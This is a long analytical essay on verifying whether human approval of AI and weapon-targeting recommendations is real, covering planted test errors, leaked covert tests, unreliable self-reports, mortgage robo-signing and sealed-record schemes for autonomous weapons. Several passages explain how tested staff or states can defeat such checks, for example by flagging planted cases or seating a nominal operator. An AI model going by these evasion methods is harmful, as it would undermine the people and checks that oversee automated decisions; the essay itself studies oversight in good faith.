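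Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People became much more willing to say that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless object did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be somewhat too high. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also look at fewer objects before giving up.

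Telling people after every case whether they were right made the shift larger. The most likely explanation is that nearly all of this feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. An approver who learns each evening that all 400 of the day's approvals were correct gets the same confirmation.

Planted errors may counteract this by making bad cases less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Adding extra trials that always contained a T, with feedback afterwards, helped the students find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary trials. In the next experiment, the target could be a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, students got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested the reason. Students looked first at shapes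 resembling the targets planted most often, but they did not inspect more of the screen.

If an office plants only misread payslips, its approvers may therefore get better at noticing those but no better at noticing a wrong address or a child missing from the file. Searching for letters is very different from reading a benefits file, and the gain may not carry over to every job. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

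The frequency of planted errors also affects the measurement. Approvers who see a planted error every day are working under better conditions for noticing errors than those who see a real one once a week, and their attention may fall again when the test ends. An organisation can avoid this by making planted errors a permanent part of the job, as airports do, so that it tests approvers under their normal working conditions.

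Attention also drops within a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, cites a study of airport screeners in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The European Union lets screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. In the 400-a-day office, an approver reviews about 17 files in 20 minutes, then continues for another seven hours and 40 minutes. A tester should spread the planted errors over the whole day, because a test given only at nine in the morning would overstate approvers' detection rates.

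### Plants that look like plants

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images that their airport's system had produced. They judged that 34 per cent either contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for trays of loose items and 8 per cent for closed bags.

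Screeners who learn to look for such flaws can score well on planted images without getting better at finding weapons. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average catch rate rose over the four years until it approached the maximum. Training and experience may explain the rise, but screeners may also have come to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as little as 10 per cent of them in a year.

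In an office, the signs of a planted error would be different but just as easy to learn. An invented claimant has no earlier correspondence, and the file may be only a day old. Plants are more realistic when they copy real mistakes that an audit has found, with the names and dates changed, but this limits them to kinds of error that somebody has already noticed. Errors that nobody has ever caught are probably the hardest to spot, and they can't be copied. Anthropic's commands were "clearly dangerous", so its testers would probably have done even worse with subtle ones.

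Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", suggest that when an overseer misses one, the employer should give them a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to improve their score. Approvers who fear for their jobs will put more effort into recognising planted errors, and may warn their colleagues when they find one.

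### When a plant escapes from the test

In April 2006 a screener at Atlanta's main airport saw a planted image of what looked like a bomb on her X-ray screen. The software normally flashes a message that the image is a test, as Schneier (2006) explains in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*, but this time no message appeared. Staff searched the bags by hand and found nothing. Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, and arriving flights ran at least 90 minutes late, according to AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*.

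The Atlanta screener did her job, and the failure caused a delay. A planted military target would be most dangerous when the approver wrongly approves it, because approval would start the process that leads to a strike. Only the cancellation step would then prevent an attack on whatever is really at those coordinates. Targeting software that passes approved targets straight to a unit, with a proposed route and munitions, leaves little opportunity to cancel. A planted entry that someone forgot to delete would also remain in the target database as a false record, the sort that put the school in Minab on the American list.

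Armies can instead run the test as an exercise, using old files on a system that is not connected to any weapon. The approvers would know it was an exercise, however, and might read more carefully than they do when tired and under pressure in a war. A high score would show that they can recognise a bad target, but not that they do so under pressure. A low score would be more informative, because people who miss bad targets in an exercise are unlikely to do better in combat.

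If errors are planted often, approvers may also start to treat every odd case as another test. Buser and colleagues note a version of this problem at airports, where screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake threat.

### Warning the people under test

A planted error works only if the approver doesn't know it is coming, and the organisation being tested often knows. At San Francisco airport, a private security contractor tracked undercover testers on surveillance cameras and warned screeners before the testers reached them. A federal inspector general confirmed that this happened between August 2003 and May 2004, according to News On 6's *Report supports charge that airport screeners were alerted to covert testers*. A former employee brought the practice to light.

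In April 2006 the same inspector general's office was secretly testing security at 14 American airports. After the third, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, sent about 388 of its staff an email titled "Notice of Possible Security Test". It explained how the testers altered the dates on boarding passes and described one of the testers. A senior official recalled the message after 14 minutes, but at least 187 people received it, including four at airports still to be tested, and nobody told the inspectors.

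The TSA denied that it meant to tip off its staff. It argued that airport police had spread the word first, that the duty officer who sent the email did not know what the incidents really were, and that the tests mainly concerned airports and airlines. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) rejects this account, partly because staff had alerted neither the FBI nor their own intelligence section, as they would have done if they had truly suspected impostors.

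Guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee had even better information. Before a mock attack in June 2003, computer simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four scenarios. They won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) established that two of the guards had watched the simulations the day before. Several current and former guards told the inspectors that such leaks went back to the mid-1980s, and that managers had revealed which building and wall the attackers would choose. The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to support them, and the two employees the guards named denied it. The contractor that employed the guards had also helped plan the tests, and part of its fee depended on its performance.

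The inspectors recommended stronger barriers between the people who plan a test and those who take it. The DOE Office of Inspector General later reported that in 2012, an inspector at the same site found a copy of the guards' written test for the next day in the patrol car of the official escorting him.

The site manager at Y-12 noticed the cheating because he could compare the result with a prediction. An inspector of approvals can make a similar comparison. If reviewers under comparable conditions catch 14 per cent of planted errors and one office catches all 20 planted in its work, its approvers may be excellent, but the inspector should find out who knew about the test.

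An organisation that wants to know how its approvers perform can avoid most of these problems. It controls the queue, it can tell only two or three people who don't report to the approvers' manager, and it has no reason to cheat. An outside inspector has to ask the organisation to let the planted errors in, and the engineers who insert them can also mark them for the approvers. A dishonest office could then pass a test with 20 planted errors among 8,000 cases by reading only those 20 files properly, which takes an hour and 40 minutes at five minutes each, and approving the rest unread.

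## Asking approvers and organisations to report on themselves

An inspector who cannot plant errors without the organisation's help can still ask people what they do. This takes few resources and doesn't require access to the software. But some approvers don't know that they defer to the machine, and others know but have good reason to keep quiet. Organisations can also give a truthful answer that leaves out what the inspector wants to know.

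### Why approvers may not know

Deferring to a machine can feel the same as agreeing with it. The approver in the earlier example, who assumes an unexplained deposit is income after reading "probable fraud", doesn't remember deferring because she never held a different opinion. If an inspector asks why she approved the finding, she will mention the deposit, although she can't tell whether it would have bothered her if she hadn't read those words first.

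People readily give such reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned the position of the stockings when explaining their choice.

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) looked for the same blindness in people who take advice from a machine. The study analysed answers from 767 people who had read advice written by ChatGPT, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The advice changed what people thought was right, and in one version of the dilemma it reversed the majority view. Yet 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgement without it. If they were correct, the judgements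 they said they would have made should not have depended on which advice they read. In most conditions, those judgements followed the advice as closely as the actual ones did.

Only 67 per cent thought the other participants would have judged the same way without advice. An inspector might therefore get a slightly more realistic answer by asking approvers about their colleagues. However, a moral dilemma is very different from a benefits file, which usually contains facts that can settle the question.

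More recent work compares what people say about a machine's influence with how much it changed their judgements. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four Amazon products. Participants rated each product after reading its description, and again after seeing an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. They then ranked the sources by helpfulness. They ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6 per cent of cases, but the summary had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in 27 to 28 per cent. The rankings agreed with the measured influence about two thirds of the time. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The gap may also partly reflect the wording of the question, since a source can influence people without their finding it helpful.

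Self-reports contain some information. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Their self-reports therefore account for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the advice. An inspector could use a questionnaire with that accuracy to compare two large departments, but not to tell whether a particular approver is actually making decisions.

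As with Skitka's students, an approver's low opinion of the software is little reassurance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but relied on it to the same extent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science and logic questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them in 48 per cent of final conversations, and one that had always been right persuaded them in 38 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants rated the two assistants differently for deceptiveness, but relied on them about equally.

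In a later experiment, participants did learn the correct answer after each conversation, and their opinions broadly matched their behaviour. They rated AI advisers as more reliable than human ones and followed them more often. Approvers who rarely find out whether a case was bad are more like the participants who received no feedback.

People also misjudge their own use of AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that they would use it for 33 per cent of a set of tasks but used it for 47 per cent. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared users' accounts with their chat histories and found that only 12 of 52 people correctly named their most frequent type of use. An approver who is asked how often she accepts a recommendation without checking it faces a similar difficulty.

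Self-reports can also understate scrutiny. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software engineers as they reviewed code. Some of the code was labelled as AI-written, although people had written all of it. Twenty engineers said the label had not changed how they evaluated the code, but participants looked at labelled code for up to 60 per cent longer. The engineers were not necessarily wrong, since they could have spent more time applying the same criteria, but an inspector who relied on their answers would have missed the extra attention.

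### Why approvers who know may keep quiet

Many people know they approve things without reading them and will admit it to a researcher. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a risky command or reading sensitive files, without close review. The researchers had no power over these developers and kept any contact details separate from their answers. An approver who told a regulator or employer the same thing would be admitting negligence.

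The approver also has reason to expect most of the blame if something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops the idea of the "liability sponge" by comparing the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the designers and managers who had more control.

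At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much cooling water was flowing. They couldn't measure the water level in a crucial tank directly and had to infer it from the level in another tank, which was misleading. Managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage in the pipes. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

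Elish argues that the rules on autopilots can assign blame in this way almost automatically. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. A rule requiring human approval can have the same effect by naming the approver as the decision-maker.

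In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but the driver might be charged. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had apparently been looking down before the crash, so she bore some of the blame, but she had not designed the software or disabled the automatic braking.

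Blame sometimes falls on the machine rather than the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the technicians could not have known about the fault, and partly because investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it. Elish describes how people perceive responsibility, mainly in the United States, rather than how courts assign it.

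An approver who fears being blamed for the machine's mistakes gains little by speaking up early. Most of the decisions they approve unread are correct, so silence usually has no consequences, whereas admitting "I don't read most of them" gives the employer someone to blame for the next mistake. The admission also implicates colleagues who work the same way and the manager who set the quota. The Israeli officers who described 20-second reviews spoke anonymously. After an accident the incentives can change, because an approver who is already being blamed has a reason to reveal how little time they had for each review.

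### Answers that are true but hide the problem

An organisation can truthfully say that a qualified employee approves every recommendation before it takes effect, even if the employee signs off without reading anything. Wilson and colleagues compare this use of language to greenwashing, in which companies present a product as better for the environment than it is. They quote a typical definition of "human in the loop" that requires human input only "at some level", which a single click would satisfy.

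Suppose a regulator sends the 400-a-day office a form. Even if approval there has become nominal, the office could honestly answer yes to every question in the first column.

| Question on the form | What an honest "yes" leaves out | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Does a person approve every recommendation? | Whether anyone reads the file first | How many cases did each approver handle last month, in how many hours? |
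| Can approvers refuse a recommendation? | Whether they ever do | How many did each approver refuse, and for what reasons? |
| Do approvers have access to the full file? | Whether they open it | In what share of cases did the approver open the supporting documents? |
| Have approvers had training on the software's limits? | Whether they can recognise its errors | Which errors has the software made, and who found them? |
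| Does the office check the quality of approvals? | Whether it checks only for missing signatures | How many known errors did approvers catch, and how many did they miss? |

The better questions require numbers, reasons and names. An office that wants to conceal nominal approval must lie, refuse to answer or admit that it doesn't know, and the regulator can compare many of its answers with the logs. Some workplaces, however, keep few records to compare them with. Only 20 per cent of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

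The survey also shows why a general question about care is not enough. About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105 developers, 64 also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Both answers can be true, because reviewing code is different from reviewing actions. But all 105 could have sincerely said yes to an inspector who asked only "Do you review the agent's work carefully?" The researchers got a more useful answer by asking separately about seven types of action.

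An inspector can usefully ask an individual approver "How many did you refuse last month?" because the answer can be checked against the log. In 20 working days, the office that handles 400 cases a day gets 8,000, of which 160 are bad. An approver who handles all of them and catches half the errors would refuse about 80. If she says "a few dozen" and the log shows no refusals, she doesn't know how she works, and her other answers deserve less weight. If she correctly says "none", the inspector learns only what the log already showed, but can ask her why.

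**"What would have made you refuse this one?"** is harder to answer without having judged the case. Suppose the machine has concluded that a claimant no longer lives at her address. An approver who considered the evidence might say, "I would have refused if her bank statements had shown rent payments for that address." One who only clicked "approve" is more likely to give an answer that fits any file, such as "if something had looked wrong".

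The inspector would do better to ask about several files, each within minutes of its approval and with the file closed. An approver who can reopen the file may work out a reason on the spot, much as the shoppers did with the stockings. After a month, even a conscientious approver will have forgotten one file among 8,000. Good answers would show that the approver knew which facts mattered, but not that she would have noticed if those facts had been different.

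### Robo-signing in the American mortgage industry

A stricter form of self-report is to make people swear that they have checked. American mortgage companies worked under such a rule around 2010, and the scandal that followed did not involve AI. In many states, a lender must go to court before it can take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. The company that manages the loan supports the case with an affidavit, a written statement in which an employee swears under oath to have personal knowledge of the facts. Knowingly swearing to something false can be a crime.

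Some employees signed large numbers of these documents without reading them, a practice that became known as robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC, testified in June 2010 that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. According to ProPublica's *Read the depositions that sparked the foreclosure scandal*, neither he nor his team had verified the information in the affidavits. If he worked 160 hours a month, he had 96 seconds for each document when signing 6,000, and about 58 seconds when signing 10,000.

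An employee of OneWest Bank signed about 750 documents a week, according to a court ruling quoted in *Robosigner Johnson-Seck Featured Prominently In Recent "Schack" Ruling* (2010). A 40-hour week would allow more than three minutes for each, which might be enough for a simple document. But she admitted under questioning that she spent no more than 30 seconds on each and did not read them before signing. An inspector who only divided her hours by her caseload would have overestimated her time per document at least sixfold.

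Managers at Chase together signed about 18,000 documents a month, according to the *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell*. Cottrell, one of the signers, testified that she had no personal knowledge of the documents, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". The affidavits, however, claimed that the signer had this knowledge. If her staff had examined every file, somebody would at least have judged each case, but an inspector would have had to question the staff to find out whether they had personal knowledge.

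Lawyers for homeowners exposed the practice by taking depositions, in which a witness answers a lawyer's questions under oath before trial. One lawyer had already questioned Stephan, but Cox, a lawyer working on a case in Maine, wanted to go much further. According to an account quoted in emptywheel's *How Much More Foreclosure Fraud Is Under Seal?*, Cox went through the claims in Stephan's affidavits one at a time and told the court which were false. Stephan had sworn that he had personal knowledge of the facts and custody of the loan documents, and neither was true.

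Stephan was under oath both when he signed the affidavits and when he answered Cox, but only his answers to Cox revealed that his approval was nominal. The threat of punishment alone can't explain the difference. He could sign an affidavit without thinking about its wording, and nobody asked him a follow-up question. In the deposition, he had to describe what he did with a particular document, and Cox could ask what he had looked at and compare his answer with the affidavit.

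GMAC's own account was much milder. In a statement carried by National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, the company regretted a "procedural error" and said its review had found no evidence of factual misstatements about details such as the loan balance. Even if the balances were correct, that would not answer the complaint, because Stephan had sworn that he knew they were correct when he had not checked them.

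The company, by then called Ally Financial, halted evictions in 23 states, the ABA Journal reported. Peter Ticktin, a Florida lawyer defending homeowners, gathered 150 depositions from bank employees who said they had signed affidavits without reviewing the documents. According to the Star-Advertiser's *‘Robo-signers’ were no experts*, some could not define "affidavit", and several said they had known they were lying. Ticktin said the companies had hired people who would never question authority.

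Reuters later identified at least six people who were still signing thousands of mortgage assignments, which record who owns a loan, after testimony or court rulings had named them as robo-signers. They may have read the newer documents, but their employers evidently did not think the earlier testimony disqualified them.

In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including Ally and JPMorgan Chase, agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it was relief for borrowers, such as smaller loan balances. The companies also promised to base affidavits on personal knowledge, which their employees had already been swearing they had.

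The depositions worked because the homeowners' lawyers were opponents with a reason to persist and the legal power to demand answers, and because the signers knew what they had done. Stephan remembered not checking the figures, so he could say so. An approver who reads every file and unknowingly gives way to the machine could answer all of Cox's questions honestly without revealing that she does so.

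## Checking whether a rival state or firm keeps its promise of human control

A state that doubts its rival's promise to keep humans in charge of weapons can't use a court to question the rival's officers, as lawyers did with the robo-signers. It has to estimate what the rival would gain by cheating and how likely anyone is to notice.

### Temptation, suspicion and drift

Suppose nominal approval gains a party 1 unit per period, in speed or saved staff, and getting caught costs it 20. If p is the chance of getting caught in any period, the average value of cheating for one period is

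1 − 20p

Cheating is therefore worthwhile whenever p is below 5 per cent. The same threshold applies to a party that intends to cheat until someone catches it. At 5 per cent, it can expect to gain 20 units over 20 periods, which the penalty cancels. At 1 per cent, it can expect to gain 100 units over 100 periods, or 80 after the penalty. If each period is a month, a 5 per cent chance of discovery per month means a 46 per cent chance within a year.

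Detection deters only if a penalty follows. If inspectors catch 20 per cent of violators in each period, but other states punish only one in five of those caught, the chance of a penalty is 4 per cent and cheating is still worthwhile. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a party that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If a check catches 12 per cent of violators but also accuses 8 per cent of honest parties, complying lowers the risk of accusation by only 4 percentage points, which is too little to deter cheating.

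The gain from cheating also depends on the enemy. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers faster reaction probably the strongest military motive for letting weapons attack by themselves. Remote control adds seconds of communication delay and perhaps minutes of human thought. This delay hardly matters against a much weaker enemy, but against an equal one it can mean losing the target or one's own weapons. If a war between equals raises the gain from cheating from 1 unit to 10, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 5 to 50 per cent. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes the same tension in design, where it seems paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict what they can do in order to meet a requirement for human control.

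The chance of detection is probably low. Gubrud and Altmann warned in 2013 that if a semi-autonomous weapon can already find and rank targets and only waits for a "go" signal, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting. Human approval can become nominal without even that change, since the weapon, the software and the operator stay the same. Inspectors would also need a right of access. Under the December 2025 draft from the UN talks, states would only need "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents. The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems leaves the exchange of practices on legal reviews voluntary, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

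*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage. In the trust dilemma described earlier, fear of this may lead a state to cheat even if it does not want to. Suppose a state does 1 unit better by keeping the rule than by breaking it if its rival also keeps it, but 4 units worse if the rival is secretly breaking it. The state should then keep the rule only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival is doing so. If it were only 70 per cent sure, it would break the rule, even though it would prefer that both states keep it.

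Reassuring such a state can take much better inspection than deterring a cheat. If an inspection that catches 5 per cent of violators finds nothing, the state's confidence in its rival rises only from 70 to 71 per cent. To raise it to 80 per cent with one clean result, the inspection would have to catch about 42 per cent of violators. Eleven clean results from the weaker inspection would also be enough, provided that each inspection had a separate chance of finding a violation. But if inspectors only read logs that look the same whether human approval is real or nominal, they will miss nominal approval every time, and repeated clean results should not raise the state's confidence at all.

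Penalties do not deter gradual drift into nominal approval, because nobody involved is weighing a gain against a risk. Approvers read a little less each month, while the commander still believes that they read everything. Raising the penalty from 20 units to 200 would not change the approvers' habits. It might persuade the commander to test them, but a test may reveal a violation that the commander must then report or conceal. A commander who never checks can sincerely deny any violation, so a heavy penalty could make leaders less willing to check.

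### How much arms control relies on inspection

Many arms control agreements have no inspections. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. Others only require parties to report on themselves or let them raise concerns. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the American–Russian nuclear treaty New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

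States sometimes keep agreements that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on blinding lasers and on dumdum bullets, which expand inside the body. Wan and colleagues take hope from the treaty on cluster munitions, which a group of states negotiated outside the usual consensus forum, with a deadline and majority voting. They count 111 signatories and argue that the treaty has damaged the reputations of states that use these weapons, although the United States, Russia and China never signed. However, all of these weapons leave evidence that outsiders can recognise. A surgeon can identify the wound from an expanding bullet, and anyone can photograph unexploded bomblets in a field. A strike that someone approved without thinking leaves the same physical evidence as one approved after careful review, so concern for reputation does much less to hold a state to a promise of human control.

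Recent proposals for verifying military AI mostly don't address whether human approval is real. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* criticizes current AI commitments for relying on self-verification, and calls for checks by several parties and monitoring of how much computing power states use to develop military AI. Such monitoring might limit what states can build, but it can't show whether an officer reads a list of targets, because the software needs the same computing power to rank them either way.

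An inspector with full access would still lack a tested standard. *White paper* (2026), which concerns the transfer of civilian research to defence, calls meaningful human control a legal and engineering requirement but "not yet a validated interface". Its goal for 2029–2030 is to test override and abort mechanisms with real operators under realistic conditions, which it says only defence agencies have the access to do. The people best placed to develop the standard therefore work for the organisations an inspector would be judging.

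### Sealing a record of each attack

Inspecting weapons before use would not solve the problem. Altmann expects armed forces to reject inspections of their control software as far too intrusive, and a state could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easier to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and missile mounts, but about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

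Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking attacks afterwards. The scheme, which Altmann set out again in 2024, works as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The recording runs from just before the selection of the target until shortly after the order to attack.
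2. The station calculates a digital fingerprint of this recording and stores it, with the time of the order, in a "glass box". The name reflects the fact that, unlike a black box, its hardware and software are public.
3. The station sends the fingerprint and time to a second glass box on the weapon. That box also records when the weapon fired, along with a fingerprint of the weapon's own data.
4. A treaty body collects the fingerprints during periodic inspections or over a secure connection. The state keeps the recordings.
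5. Months later, when the recordings no longer matter to the fighting, the treaty body selects some attacks, either at random or because it has doubts about them. The state hands over those recordings, and the treaty body recalculates the fingerprints to see whether they match.

The fingerprint, which cryptographers call a hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. A crude version would number the letters of the alphabet and add up the numbers for each letter in the file. The word CAT gives 3 + 1 + 20 = 24. If someone changes it to BAT, the total becomes 23, and anyone who had written down 24 would know that the word had changed. Nobody can work out the word from the total alone, because many words add up to 24, but a forger could also replace CAT with ACT without changing the total.

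Real hash functions prevent this by mixing the data far more thoroughly. One common function produces a 64-character fingerprint for a file of any size. Changing a single bit of an hour-long video produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint or reconstruct the video from it. The treaty body can therefore hold proof of what a recording contained without having seen it. A recording protected in this way is called a sealed record.

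The clocks on the control station and the weapon help to show whether a person's order caused the attack. An order registered at the station at 14:03:10 could have caused a shot at 14:03:12, but not one at 14:03:05. The station's fingerprint on the weapon also shows that the two were in contact around that time. A broken link would not prove a violation, because an enemy could jam the signal just after an honest operator gave the order.

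The treaty body would not have to open many recordings. Suppose a state carries out 1,000 attacks, 50 of them without an operator. If the body opens 60 recordings at random, it has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 50. If only ten attacks had no operator, the chance is about 46 per cent. Both figures assume that the state cannot fake the recordings, and both are far above the 5 per cent in the deterrence calculation.

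A fingerprint shows that nobody has changed a recording since the station sealed it, but the recording may have been false from the start. A state could seat someone at the console to press buttons while software issued the real commands, or feed the station artificial video. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and claim only that their scheme makes the evidence hard to forge. Altmann says that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically. A state could also use unregistered weapons. The treaty body would then have no fingerprint and would have to learn of the attack from witnesses, debris or the internet.

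Drones that destroy themselves when they hit a target also destroy their glass box, so Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before impact. The station would then calculate both fingerprints. This saves the data but removes much of the protection, because a dishonest state would only have to tamper with the station.

Altmann argues that the scheme would cost little compared with the weapons, because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. The bigger concern for a military is that the times attached to stolen fingerprints would show an enemy how many attacks it had carried out and when. Altmann says that stolen fingerprints would give an enemy no useful intelligence, but this is true only of the recordings. Collecting the fingerprints less often would reduce the risk during a war.

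### Judging autonomy from speed, swarms and wreckage

Even if a state refuses to seal its records, others can still observe how it fights. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes inferring from the behaviour and remains of drones whether people controlled them. Other states could then impose sanctions. Kallenborn expects this to discourage the worst violations but not to end the use of autonomous weapons.

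Reaction speed is one clue. If a drone changes course and attacks a fraction of a second after a vehicle appears, sooner than a signal could reach an operator and return, no person chose that target at that moment. An observer needs good sensors to measure this, and a state could program its weapons to wait to avoid detection. The state would then lose some of the speed that made autonomy attractive, so the check would limit the benefit of cheating even if no violation were ever detected.

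The size of a swarm gives a rougher indication. If 200 drones attack separate targets within one minute, and choosing a target takes 30 seconds, the attacker needs at least 100 operators. An observer who knows that the unit has 20 can conclude that people did not choose most of the targets during the attack, though they may have chosen them the day before. Kallenborn notes that drones following pre-programmed GPS routes can look much like a swarm under autonomous control, but will not adapt to unexpected events. Drones adapting together to an enemy's movements are therefore stronger evidence of autonomous control than drones arriving at the same time.

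Recovered drones can provide more direct evidence. Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million drones and lose large numbers of them, so investigators have many to examine. A drone with no means of receiving remote commands probably operated autonomously. Kallenborn regards the lack of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone could not operate autonomously. Finding such a chip is only weak evidence of autonomy, because the drone may use it to process images or steer during the final approach while a person still chooses the target. Flight logs and video may help, but military drones often have encryption or self-destruct mechanisms, and investigators have fewer reference files for them than for commercial models.

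A dispute about Libya illustrates the difference between what a weapon can do and how it is used. A UN report alleged in March 2021 that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do it. Inspecting even a perfectly preserved Kargu-2 might only have confirmed the capability that Turkey conceded. A flight log or a sealed record of the attack would have provided evidence of how the drone was used.

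The two approaches work better together, because outside observers could notice suspicious attacks and the treaty body could then check the sealed records. Altmann suggests that it could demand the recordings of an attack if a weapon reacted suspiciously fast, or if a swarm split into more independent groups than the available operators could have controlled.

### When the operator is present but not judging

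Both schemes are designed mainly to detect an absent operator. An inattentive operator is harder to detect, because the person is real, the command is genuine and the drone has a working radio link.

| What happened | What the sealed record contains | What a recovered drone reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Software attacked with no operator | No command from a person, or a forged one | Possibly no means of receiving commands |
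| An operator clicked one second after the target appeared | A one-second gap before the order | A working radio link |
| An operator waited 90 seconds but saw only the label "hostile" | A screen with nothing on it to judge | A working radio link |
| An operator watched clear video for 90 seconds but would have approved anything | The same as for a careful decision | A working radio link |

The sealed record exposes the two crude cases in the middle rows because it preserves the screen and the timing, which show whether the operator had enough information and time to decide. Most organisations' logs reveal less. The record would also expose a state that claimed its operators studied live video when they saw only a coloured box. A one-second click still has to be interpreted carefully, since the operator may have watched the same target for an hour before it reappeared.

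The last row describes the kind of nominal approval that matters most for a human-approval rule, and the sealed record does not reveal it. A military that expects its recordings to be opened can train operators to wait before approving, as an office can keep files open to make its recorded review times longer.

The scheme also leaves out refusals. The station seals a record only when an operator orders an attack, so a rejected recommendation produces no fingerprint. The treaty body would find 95 attacks whether a crew refused five of 100 recommendations or none of 95. It therefore can't calculate an override rate or a catch rate, and it could hardly plant errors in the targeting queue of an army at war.

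The treaty body could learn more from known mistakes. If an attack turns out to have killed civilians, the body can open the recording and see whether the mistake was visible on the screen. One missed ambulance might be an understandable error, but ten recordings with ambulances in plain view would suggest that the crew was not judging its targets. The body would still not know how many other mistakes the crew had prevented, and it could find the pattern only after the attacks.

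### Decisions made before anyone chooses a weapon

Both proposals concern individual weapons, but targeting-support systems influence the decision much earlier. A sealed record of the Minab launch might have shown an alert crew carrying out a valid order to fire at the coordinates it received. The debris identified the missile as a Tomahawk but could not show who had last checked what stood at those coordinates. The failure was in a database entry and the reviews that relied on it, which a recording that starts just before the launch would not cover.

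Neither scheme covers crewed aircraft. Software can select a building, a commander can approve the choice without reviewing it, and a pilot can drop the bomb by hand. The attack will then appear to be under complete human control. A state could therefore comply with a treaty on autonomous weapons while software chose most of its targets.

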